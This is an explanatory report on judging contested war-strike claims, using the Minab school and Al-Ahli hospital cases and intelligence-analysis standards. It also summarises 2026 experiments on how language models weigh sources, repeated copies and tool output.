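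Agencies must keep, for at least a year, a copy of any web page or other source that may change or disappear. A separate standard covers open sources in more detail. The Federation of American Scientists dates its latest version to 2 December 2024. Pangea Research says the standard explains how to cite social media posts and document the use of AI tools.

When agencies prepare an analysis for public release, they remove the sourcing information. An AI agent that finds a declassified American assessment of a strike is therefore reading an interested party's conclusion and can't tell from the document whether it rests on ten origins or one. The agent can't count the assessment as a second origin unless it has some other reason to think it is one.

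### Words for probability

Directive 203 also defines words such as "likely". The British government has a similar list of definitions, the probability yardstick, and the current version is in its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
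| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

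The two lists mostly agree but differ in the middle. The local reporter's claim left belief in a hit at 40%. An American analyst would have to call that "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and a worried relative would probably react differently to each phrase. In NATO's draft manual, which has only five bands, 40% is on the border between "unlikely" and "even chance".

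The British ranges leave gaps, so an estimate of exactly 50% has no term. The American ranges share endpoints, so an estimate of 80% could be either "likely" or "very likely". Neither list has a term for certainty.

### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgement is, not how probable the event is. Suppose two agents both think there is a 40% chance that a missile hit the station. One has the local reporter's claim and a long record of her earlier reports, so it knows fairly well how often she is wrong. The other has a stranger's Telegram post and a guess about how often strangers invent such things. The second agent should have less confidence in its estimate, which could fall sharply if somebody found that the account had faked strikes before.

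British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. NATO's scale gives more weight to the number of sources. High confidence requires evidence from several kinds of collection, so a single-source claim can't reach it. A claim that is "credible and plausible but lacks correlation" gets moderate confidence, and one from a collector of dubious reliability gets low confidence.

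ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that a hit is unlikely" is hard to read, and a hurried reader may remember only "high confidence" and "hit". Analysts can avoid this by using separate sentences, for example: "A hit is unlikely. Our confidence in that judgment is low, because nobody outside the country has been able to see the site."

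Critics point out that probability and confidence can't be completely independent. A well-calibrated agent that gives a claim a probability of 95% should expect new evidence to lower it to 50% or less at most one time in ten. If the agent thinks such a drop is more likely than that, 95% is too high. So "low confidence" makes sense alongside "roughly even chance" but makes little sense alongside "almost certain". Irwin and Mandel found in 2023 that both analysts and laypeople treat probability and confidence as related.

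The rule is still useful as advice about wording. If an agent writes that something is almost certain but that the evidence is poor, it should lower the probability.

### Whether readers understand the words

The case for fixed terms goes back to a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office produced it, had odds of about 65% in mind. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase without noticing that they understood it differently. When he asked them what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

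Publishing a list of definitions doesn't solve this by itself. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, say that the lists vary greatly between organisations and that only a few have been tested empirically. Wintle and colleagues tested the American list in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) by giving 924 people short texts containing its terms. Readers who saw only the words interpreted them in line with the official ranges about 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the range was printed in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the definitions in a pop-up or behind a link hardly helped.

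Numbers would be simpler than words, and in January 1976 the DIA began adding percentages to two of its main product lines. The UK government makes the usual objection that most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. It also says that it chose the terms and ranges in its yardstick to match what an average reader takes them to mean, and that a yardstick stops analysts from relying on vague words such as "might".

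A range such as 30–50% would also avoid false precision. Some evidence suggests that analysts can use numerical probabilities well. In a 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated, erring mostly toward too little confidence. However, checking calibration this way requires known outcomes, so nobody can do it for claims about strikes that a censor still hides.

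Good wording doesn't correct a bad judgement either. An analyst could have described Curveball in exemplary form and still wrongly believed him. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compares three tests that services apply: whether an analysis met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision. He finds all of them imperfect.

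### What an AI agent can borrow

Source descriptors are the practice that transfers best to AI agents, because an agent can usually work out from public information who first made a claim, whether they could have seen the event, and what they gain if people believe them. An agent can also keep the information separate from its own judgement and save a copy of each page it relied on. In a war, people delete posts and outlets rewrite articles, so without a copy the agent may be unable to show later what it had read.

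An AI agent might be better than a person at following the rule to grade a report's source and contents independently. An officer who knows that a report came from a trusted source can't forget that while judging the contents. A developer can remove the source's name and have one run of a model judge how credible the claim is, then have another run judge the source. The separation won't be perfect, because the wording often reveals the source.

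The reliability letters don't work well for AI agents. When an intelligence service grades an informant A or B, the letter summarises a secret file, which sometimes covers years of reports that the service was able to check. An agent has no comparable file on a nurse, a Telegram account or a user who has just heard an explosion, so it would have to grade most of its sources F, meaning that their reliability cannot be judged. It can look up the public record of a large news agency or a defence ministry, but censorship distorts that record.

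Intelligence services can also withdraw a report. When the CIA stopped trusting Curveball, it could notify the offices that had received his reports. An AI agent gets no such notice when an outlet's source turns out to have lied, and the old articles stay online alongside the corrections. The agent has to search for a retraction itself, especially if the claim is more than a few days old.

A service that doubts a report can collect more evidence. It can send a drone over the power station or go back to an informant with another question. An agent can search again, try another language, or ask the user what they saw and heard from where they are. It shouldn't ask a user in Shiraz to go out and film the damage, given the warning Iran's judiciary issued in March.

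## Two contested strikes followed from first report to investigation

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Iranian officials announced that a strike had hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. On 17 October 2023, Gaza's health ministry announced that an Israeli air strike had hit Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Both announcements came from interested parties, and foreign reporters could not get to either site to check. Later evidence supported most of the Minab claim but supported the Al-Ahli claim less well. Most investigators think a misfired Palestinian rocket probably caused the hospital explosion.

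An agent asked about either event on the first evening couldn't have known any of this. A fair test compares its answer with what the evidence supported at the time, which depended on whether the user asked what had happened, who had done it or how many people had died.

### The first day in Minab

In one of the earliest official statements, a deputy governor of Hormozgan province said the Israeli army had hit a girls' school and killed five students, according to Nessuno tocchi Caino's *IRAN*. *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), by the Norway-based rights group Hengaw, lists the official tolls that followed that day: 24, 40, 53, 65, 85 and finally 108.

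All of these officials worked for the Iranian state, and the internet shutdown made it hard for residents to contradict them. But inventing a wrecked school would have been risky, because residents could go and look. The rising death toll wasn't suspicious in itself, since rescuers find more bodies as they dig. An agent relying only on these officials could reasonably have thought it 75% likely that something had hit the school.

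Video from the scene soon made that nearly certain. By 2 March, New Lines Magazine and others had geolocated footage of the damaged building, though geolocation can't show when the footage was filmed. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) also placed a clip in Minab, but AFP couldn't confirm its date.

Human Rights Watch (2026) timed the strike using a satellite image that showed the school undamaged at 10:23 a.m. and the first video of the attack, which was online by 11:47. The strike therefore happened within those 84 minutes. Iranian officials put it at about 10:45. An injured teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, put the first hit at around 11:16.

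Shadows can sometimes settle such a difference, because the sun's position at a given place and time determines the direction they fall. In Minab that day, the shadow of an upright post would have pointed about 28 degrees west of north at 10:45, but only about 16 degrees at 11:16. An investigator can measure that angle by matching a wall or kerb in a video to a satellite map. *Two Waves of Bombing*, by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, used this method on two later videos and found an apparent time gap between strikes on the compound.

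Three days after the strike, IranWire reasonably asked why boys had been at a girls' school, why state agencies had used AI-generated images, and why there seemed to be too few graves. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Human Rights Watch counted at least 100 new grave sites in an aerial picture of the cemetery, and at least two funerals reportedly took place elsewhere. Chatbots later misidentified a photograph of the graves. If the agencies did use fake images, an agent should trust their other pictures less, but that wouldn't change the fact that the school was in ruins.

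### The theory of a misfired Iranian missile

It took longer to find out who was responsible. The deputy governor had blamed Israel, but on the first day IntelliNews published *US missiles kill 108 children in strike on school in Iran* (2026). The headline was right about the missiles, but an agent that repeated it as fact would have been right by luck, because nobody had yet published evidence of the weapon.

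On 1 March an Israeli military spokesman told reporters he was "not aware of an Israeli or an American strike there". A day later he told NPR only that he knew of no Israeli operation in the area. The US military said it was looking into the reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American forces wouldn't deliberately target a school, which didn't rule out their having hit one by mistake.

Meanwhile, supporters of Iran's exiled royal family blamed a failed IRGC missile launch. Their photograph of the launch came from another town. They then shared a screenshot of a supposed IRGC confession, which the journalist Jasper Nathaniel traced to a Telegram channel that supports the monarchy. Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, Danny Danon, also suggested that an errant Iranian missile was responsible, according to The Times of Israel's *Responsibility unclear for strike on girls' school*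 (2026). People sometimes fabricate evidence for true claims, so the fake evidence didn't rule out a misfire.

The satellite images were a much better reason to doubt the theory. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) reported on 4 March that a clinic and several other buildings beside the school had also been targets. One failed missile might hit a school by chance, but it wouldn't also put holes in the roofs of the buildings beside it. Human Rights Watch found at least eight direct hits across the compound. Five of them, including the one on the school, were consistent with a munition that entered through a roof before exploding.

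The images also suggested that somebody might have aimed at the school because its building had once been part of the IRGC base. Human Rights Watch dates the wall separating the two to between February and September 2016, while Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* says an image from mid-2015 already shows the building walled off. In 2013 the building was still inside the base, and anyone working from images taken that year would have taken it for a military one. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite imagery at Middlebury College, told NPR that planners might not have updated their target list. He also thought a strike so far south and east was more likely to be American than Israeli. The Pentagon's map of strikes, shown that same day, had a mark at Minab.

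### The missile video and the Berkeley Protocol

On 8 March Iran's semiofficial Mehr news agency released a three-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. Bellingcat's Trevor Ball geolocated it and identified the missile as an American Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have in this war. According to Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165* (2026), the Associated Press (AP) independently confirmed the location. Reuters showed the video to five munitions experts. Four thought the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, and one thought it was a glide bomb.

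An interested party had released the video eight days after the event, so its origin was a reason for caution. The Berkeley Protocol, a set of standards for investigations that use online material, explains how to handle such evidence. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published it in 2020, mainly so that the results could be useful in court. It divides verification into three kinds of analysis:

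- **Source analysis** asks who made and published the material, and why. Mehr had a clear interest, and whoever filmed the strike is unknown to the public.
- **Technical analysis** examines the file for signs of editing and for metadata, such as the time of recording. Social media platforms often strip metadata out.
- **Content analysis** compares what is visible with other evidence. Reuters dated the video by comparing it with footage of the aftermath and with images of the buildings intact that morning.

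Under the protocol, investigators should also test several explanations rather than look for support for one, and preserve what they collect. They save the page with its address and the time of capture, and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. A matching hash in court proves that the file hasn't changed since the investigator saved it, but not that the video was genuine.

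OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) judged the video authentic partly because it matched known details such as the sign at the clinic entrance. It noted that AI-generated videos typically lacked details of little-known places. An agent should give more weight to the matching sign than to this general weakness of fakes, because the weakness may disappear as video generators improve.

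The video showed a missile hitting a building near the school. It established that the United States had attacked the compound, but a stray Iranian missile could in theory have hit the school during that attack. On 9 March the state-controlled *Tehran Times* published photographs of what it called remnants of the missile that struck the school. Reuters asked Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, to examine the photographs, and he found no sign of manipulation. Two of the parts matched documented Tomahawk remnants from 2025, but Reuters couldn't confirm that the parts were found at the school. Investigators can identify a weapon from its remnants, but to link it to a particular strike they also need to know who collected the remnants and where.

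The table follows an agent that initially assigned a 45% probability to an American strike, 35% to an Israeli strike and 20% to an Iranian misfire. The second column gives the assumed probabilities of seeing the new evidence under each explanation, in that order.

| New evidence | Probability of seeing it | US | Israel | Misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (28 February) | – | 45% | 35% | 20% |
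| Precise hits across the compound | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.06 | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| Location and Israel's denial | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0.8 | 81% | 16% | 4% |
| Tomahawk beside the school | 0.5 / 0.02 / 0.4 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| Leaked findings of the US inquiry | 0.5 / 0.05 / 0.05 | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

These numbers are rough guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the agent's starting estimate. If the agent had started with a 50% chance of a misfire because of Al-Ahli, the same evidence would still have raised its estimate of an American strike to about 98%.

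### What the US military has admitted

The leaks in the last row came on 11 March. The *New York Times* reported that a military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials for the same finding, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited one. The next day Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeated the *Times* report. All four accounts trace back to one inquiry, and some may come from the same officials, so an agent should not count them as separate confirmations.

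The leaks were still strong evidence. President Trump had said on 7 March, "in my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran", and officials had little reason to contradict him with a false story that blamed their own side. There were possible motives, such as a quarrel inside the Pentagon, so the table gives a 5% chance of such leaks if the United States had not carried out the strike.

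In July, Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that the military's first damage reviews had pointed to American responsibility within a week. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had held the investigators' findings since April. A US official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years. The Pentagon also hadn't ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One of CNN's sources said this was because the Pentagon was "in damage control", while the US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. Trump told Fox News that an American mistake was "possible", but doubted anybody could write a conclusive report and suggested that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated.

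The latest account of the official position is from October. In *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, DeCamp (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers intended to hold back the findings until after the elections on 3 November. According to Bloomberg, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. The administration had still not admitted carrying out the strike. An agent should therefore write that the evidence points very strongly to the United States, and that the administration hasn't accepted responsibility.

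### Counting the dead in Minab

The death toll deserved the most doubt of anything in the Iranian claim. On 1 March the Minab prosecutor said 165 students had died, although he had earlier given the school's total enrolment as 170. Hengaw called the figure "particularly striking", and an agent that noticed how close the two numbers were should have doubted the toll too. (An education ministry spokesman later put the enrolment at 264.) But the agent should not have concluded that few children had died. An honest estimate that evening would have been about 80 to 180 deaths.

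Iranian state media raised the toll to 168 by 4 March, and the Iranian Red Crescent later gave 175. By 7 March, Human Rights Watch had found only 82 names, at least 63 of which appeared to be children's. It found 57 on a list by the county governor's office and the rest on a sports federation's list and in writing on coffins and body bags. Amnesty International could not corroborate the toll (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The shutdown had kept both organisations from speaking to witnesses.

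A count of named victims is a minimum, but readers can easily mistake it for an estimate of the total. The website Iran Today reports that Hengaw had identified only 58 victims by name after three weeks. Hengaw's statement of 1 March contains only the official figures, so an agent shouldn't cite 58 as Hengaw's toll based on that website alone. Even if Hengaw confirmed 58 names, it may have been unable to identify the other victims during a blackout.

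In April the prosecutor reduced the toll from 168 to 156, after DNA tests and what he called detailed investigations. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, which could explain an honest overcount. Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) gives state television's figure of 155. The two breakdowns match except that the prosecutor also counted a pregnant teacher's unborn child.

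The reduction made the new figure more credible, because Iran had reasons to keep the old one. Its team at the talks with Washington had named itself "Minab 168", and its footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some outlets missed the change, including CNN, whose July article still cited Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

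The AP's reconstruction, also from July, relied on Airwars for the death toll. Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168. Its researchers compared dozens of sources and rebuilt family trees, partly to connect siblings and parents. Under the group's rules, a name from a government official doesn't count toward the minimum until an independent source supports it. Airwars found that support for 152 of the 156 victims named by the prosecutor.

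That independence is limited because many of the sources are interviews with relatives in Iranian media, published while the state controlled coverage of the strike, and the AP found that families feared punishment for speaking out. But it would be hard to invent more than 150 people with matching relatives, teachers and funerals in one town, where neighbours would know who was missing. Airwars' page, last updated on 8 October, also gives a minimum of 157 at the top and 152 further down, though the lower figure may be left over from an earlier version. An agent can safely say that about 155 to 170 people died, most of them children.

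### The first night at Al-Ahli

The explosion at Al-Ahli happened in the hospital's car park at about 7 p.m., ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, while displaced families were sheltering in the grounds. The health ministry in Gaza, which Hamas runs, blamed an Israeli air strike and soon said at least 500 people had died. The next day it put the toll at 471 dead and 342 injured. Israel's military denied responsibility and blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, which also denied responsibility.

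The *New York Times* first ran the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". It later changed "strike" to "blast". On 23 October, its editors admitted in a note that the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and hadn't made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. The headline named its source only after stating the claim, and it didn't identify that source as a party to the war.

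The ministry's claim was plausible that evening. Israel had dropped thousands of bombs on Gaza in ten days, and a projectile had damaged the same hospital three days earlier. But Palestinian rockets sometimes fell short and landed in Gaza. An agent might have started with a 50% chance of an Israeli bomb, 15% for a smaller Israeli weapon such as a shell, and 35% for a Palestinian rocket. The ministry would almost certainly have blamed Israel in all three cases, and Israel would very probably have denied it, so their statements should hardly have changed those figures. An agent could have said that Israel was somewhat more likely to be responsible, but not that Israel was definitely responsible.

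### What investigators found in the car park

Photographs taken in daylight on 18 October showed burnt cars, a crater about a metre across and hospital buildings that were still standing. A large bomb dropped from an aircraft usually leaves a much wider crater. If damage like this had a probability of 0.02 after a large bomb, 0.3 after a smaller Israeli weapon and 0.5 after a Palestinian rocket, the probability of a large bomb would fall from 50% to 4%, and that of a rocket would rise to 76%. A smaller Israeli weapon would have a probability of 20%, so the crater is much stronger evidence against the ministry's claim of an air strike than against Israeli responsibility in general.

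French military intelligence and Canada's defence department concluded within days that a Palestinian rocket was the more likely cause. American intelligence officials said on 24 October they had high confidence that Israel was not responsible, but only low confidence that Islamic Jihad was. These governments were all friendly to Israel and had many of the same photographs and videos, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected investigators would be.

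One of those videos turned out to be misleading. An Al Jazeera broadcast showed a light climb over Gaza and burst shortly before the explosion at the hospital. Israeli and American officials and an early AP visual analysis cited it as footage of a rocket breaking up. The *New York Times* then used footage from other cameras to draw a line from each camera toward the light. From where the lines crossed, its reporters worked out that the object had come from Israel and exploded about two miles from the hospital. It was probably an Israeli interceptor and had nothing to do with the blast. A Palestinian rocket could still have hit the car park, but an agent that had become more confident of this because of the video should have returned to its earlier level of confidence.

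In November 2023, Human Rights Watch concluded that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use. It relied on the crater, the fragmentation marks, the fireball and the sound before the impact, but its researchers hadn't visited the site. The research group Forensic Architecture argued instead that marks around the crater suggested a projectile from the direction of Israel, and it later questioned Israel's account of the rocket barrage. A shell or small missile is harder to rule out than a large bomb.

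Weapon remnants might have settled the question, but Hamas, which controlled the site, never let independent investigators examine any. One official told the *New York Times* that the missile had dissolved "like salt in the water". If the parts had been Israeli, Hamas would have had a strong reason to display them, as Iranian media did with what they said were Tomahawk parts from Minab. The lack of remnants is therefore evidence for a rocket, but not proof, because people may have cleared the car park before anyone thought to keep them.

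The death toll at Al-Ahli is still disputed. American intelligence estimated 100 to 300 deaths, probably toward the lower end. Human Rights Watch thought the ministry's figure looked too high for the visible damage, and found it unusual for an explosion to kill more people than it injured. An agent that doubted the Minab toll for that second reason would have been misled, since about 156 people died there and 95 were injured. But the Minab school collapsed on the people inside, whereas most of the people at Al-Ahli were outdoors.

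### Why two cases can't give a base rate

| Part of the first claims | Minab | Al-Ahli |
|---|---|---|
| Something exploded there | Correct | Correct |
| Who was responsible | One early official blamed Israel, and the evidence points to the United States | The ministry blamed Israel, and most investigators think a Palestinian rocket more likely |
| How many died | 168 was at most about 8% too high, but "165 students" was far too high | 471 is well above other published estimates, and the true number is unknown |

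The two cases in this table can't establish how often officials' claims are true, or show that officials are right about explosions and unreliable about everything else. Suppose an agent starts by treating every accuracy rate for official attributions as equally likely, then counts Minab as a success, because Iran soon blamed the United States as well, and Al-Ahli as a failure. Its 95% range for the rate would run from 9% to 91%. The range would change if the agent instead used the deputy governor's first statement about Minab and counted it as a failure.

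These cases also aren't typical. Investigators spent months on them because many people had reportedly died and governments disagreed about who was responsible. A shell that kills two people in a village rarely gets a satellite analysis or a list of names, and claims about it may be more or less accurate than the claims in these cases. The two claims also came from different sources, and a Gaza ministry's record is weak evidence of how reliable an Iranian prosecutor is.

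To get a useful estimate of how often one ministry's strike claims are accurate, a researcher would need to collect every claim it made over a fixed period, before knowing which were true, and record the location, attribution and toll separately. Someone would then have to check every claim, including those from places where police arrest people for filming.

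## Experiments on how language models weigh sources and copies

Researchers can test how a language model weighs sources by inventing a fact, attributing it to different sources, and measuring how the model's answer changes. A real air strike can't be rerun with a different source reporting it. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly with fictional people and places so that the models couldn't rely on their training text.

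### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. They first ran 7,440 of these conflicts without naming sources. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

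Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Nothing in the tables could settle the conflict, so the best answer was "Can't be answered." When the researchers added that option and named the sources, nine of the models gave it an average probability of less than 13%. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%.

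Preferring government sources makes sense for the kind of agency in this experiment, such as a civil registry, which has records of births and little reason to lie about them. A defence ministry at war may also have good records, but it has a stake in what people believe. Suppose the careful local reporter says a missile hit the power station, which raises an agent's belief in the strike from 10% to 40%, and the ministry denies it. If the ministry would deny 95% of false reports and 90% of true ones, its denial should lower that belief only to 39%, but a model that settles conflicts by type of source would accept the denial.

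Censorship makes this preference for official sources more dangerous, because official statements may be the only accounts that people can legally publish. The preference also doesn't help a model choose between two governments that contradict each other. When a ministry admits a loss, the model would believe it only because the source is a ministry, but the real reason to believe it is that the admission harms the ministry.

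Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and that special interests can capture institutions. Their experiment doesn't show how strongly a model would favour a government's account of an air strike. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning step by step.

Models can also give a claim more weight because of how its writer describes the source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. All nine models in this part of the study adopted a wrong answer more often when it arrived as the output of a software tool than when a user stated it. They also adopted it more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is". The median difference between the two wordings was about 18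 percentage points.

This could matter for an AI agent, because search results reach it as tool output. Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight each model gave to the view it held before seeing the suggested answer. Under Bayes' rule this weight would be 1. It was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the suggestion came from a user, and between 0 and 0.44 when it came from a tool. With a weight of 0.4, an agent would treat a prior of 10% as if it were 29%, and the local reporter's claim would raise its belief to 71% instead of 40%. Nobody has shown that the arithmetic result carries over to news, but if it does, agents will be too easily persuaded by surprising search results.

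### What repetition does

Schuster and colleagues then added a third table that repeated the weaker source's version, and every model favoured the social media user over the government. Showing the same user's table twice moved the probabilities by an average of 30 points, and showing identical tables from two different users moved them by 34. Naming both users above a single table moved them by only 6. The models were reacting mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who supported it.

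Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better, and when combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect by up to 79% in one small model. But the researchers designed the training to preserve the model's original preferences, so it would also preserve a preference for governments.

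Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people as "True" or "False". The claims appeared in reports from invented outlets. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table gives the share each model accepted with different kinds of report.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
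|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The models could not identify these claims as false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Accepting a claim from a single report is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Llama 3.2's mistake was that its acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71% when the extra reports contained nothing new. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different problem, since it already accepted claims after one report from an unknown outlet.

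Llama 3.2 seems to have reacted to the number of outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, it accepted none of the claims, while phi4 still accepted 62%. Relying on the number of outlets could mislead an agent that finds one state agency's dispatch in a dozen newspapers. Well-known names didn't increase acceptance, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims when identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News than when it came from invented outlets.

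In another version, the models could also answer "Unsure". After one report, phi4 chose "Unsure" for 68% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 89%, which is a reasonable response to a single-source claim. After three copies, phi4 answered "True" to 96% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 59%. Copies may therefore remove a model's doubt even when developers let the model express it.

A text can even gain influence when software splits it into more records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models 160 words from one document that supported one side of a question. Presenting the same words in the same order as four records instead of one raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 points. Merging four separate sources into one record cut their influence by 9 to 32 points.

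Some of this effect came from the headings and labels that extra records add. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same layout and length, the effects ranged from less than 1 point to 13 points. In another test, with invented product reviews, splitting one campaign's text raised its influence by 27 points in one model and lowered it by 4 in another. Search software often cuts long pages into passages, so a long government statement could gain influence over a short report that contradicts it. A developer would have to measure the effect on the model they use.

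### Telling a model where reports come from

When Metales and colleagues told the models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story (last column of the table above), Llama 3.2 and phi4 didn't change their answers significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted somewhat fewer claims when there were three copies, and only 20% when there were ten.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, which was also an error. It accepted about 64% of claims when it saw a single report, so it would have accepted about as many here if the note had made it count the three copies as one report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning. An agent that did this in a war would dismiss real strikes whenever somebody pointed out that all the coverage came from one agency. When Gemini 2.5 Pro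 could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note, which is much better.

A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked better than the note for some models. Acceptance fell to 42% for Llama 3.2 and 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but was still 88% for phi4.

A model may also know which source is more reliable without using that knowledge. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this on 13 models with 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources contradicted each other. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports, but only four of the other's. In separate requests, the researchers asked each model which source had the better record and which version of events it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how often the model changed sides.

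Another test varied whether agreeing reports came from separate observations or a single shared one. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
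| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but swapping the records did not change its answers. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either version of events as correct. But if the weaker source is right only half the time and nothing else distinguishes the reports, the stronger source is right about seven times in eight. A model that has to choose should therefore choose the report from the source with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol always did. The test recorded only the model's choice, so it would not detect a change in confidence too small to alter that choice.

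The measured effect of independence also depends on the set-up. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence in the test shown in the table, but in a simpler comparison its choices shifted by 42 points depending on whether two messengers carried the same observation or two separate ones. In that comparison, the older Qwen3.5-27B behaved much as it should. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2 points, adding a second messenger with the same observation moved them by 6, and adding a second observation moved them by 59. The scenarios stated which observation each messenger was carrying.

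Kawada and Kellis found a larger gap between how models judge evidence and how they use it. They asked models to check proposed solutions to logic puzzles, then later offered the same solutions while the models were solving those puzzles. Models that had correctly rejected a solution still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. So even if an agent correctly calls a source unreliable when asked, it may still rely on that source in its answer.

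Zhang and colleagues partly closed this gap. When they restated the facts about each source next to the question, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging those facts by source made little difference, but adding an explicit rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64 points. Another model of the same size ended at 65, while a smaller one stayed below 1 point throughout. A developer could put each source's record and interests beside the user's question, along with a rule for using them, and check that changing the record changes the answer.

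### When to count each source once

Counting each source once, however many reports come from it, avoids double counting. This is right for exact copies, but it discards evidence when the reports contain separate errors.

Shao and colleagues tested the rule with their model of three reports per source, each right 65% of the time. They used two such sources and varied the correlation between the errors of one source's reports from 0 to 1. To picture the two extremes, suppose an engineer at the power station tells three journalists whether a missile hit it:

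- **Correlation of 1.** The engineer is right 65% of the time, and the journalists always repeat her correctly. If she is wrong, all three are wrong, so the second and third articles add nothing.
- **Correlation of 0.** The engineer is always right, but each journalist has a separate 35% chance of misunderstanding her. Three articles that agree are then strong evidence, because three separate misunderstandings are unlikely.

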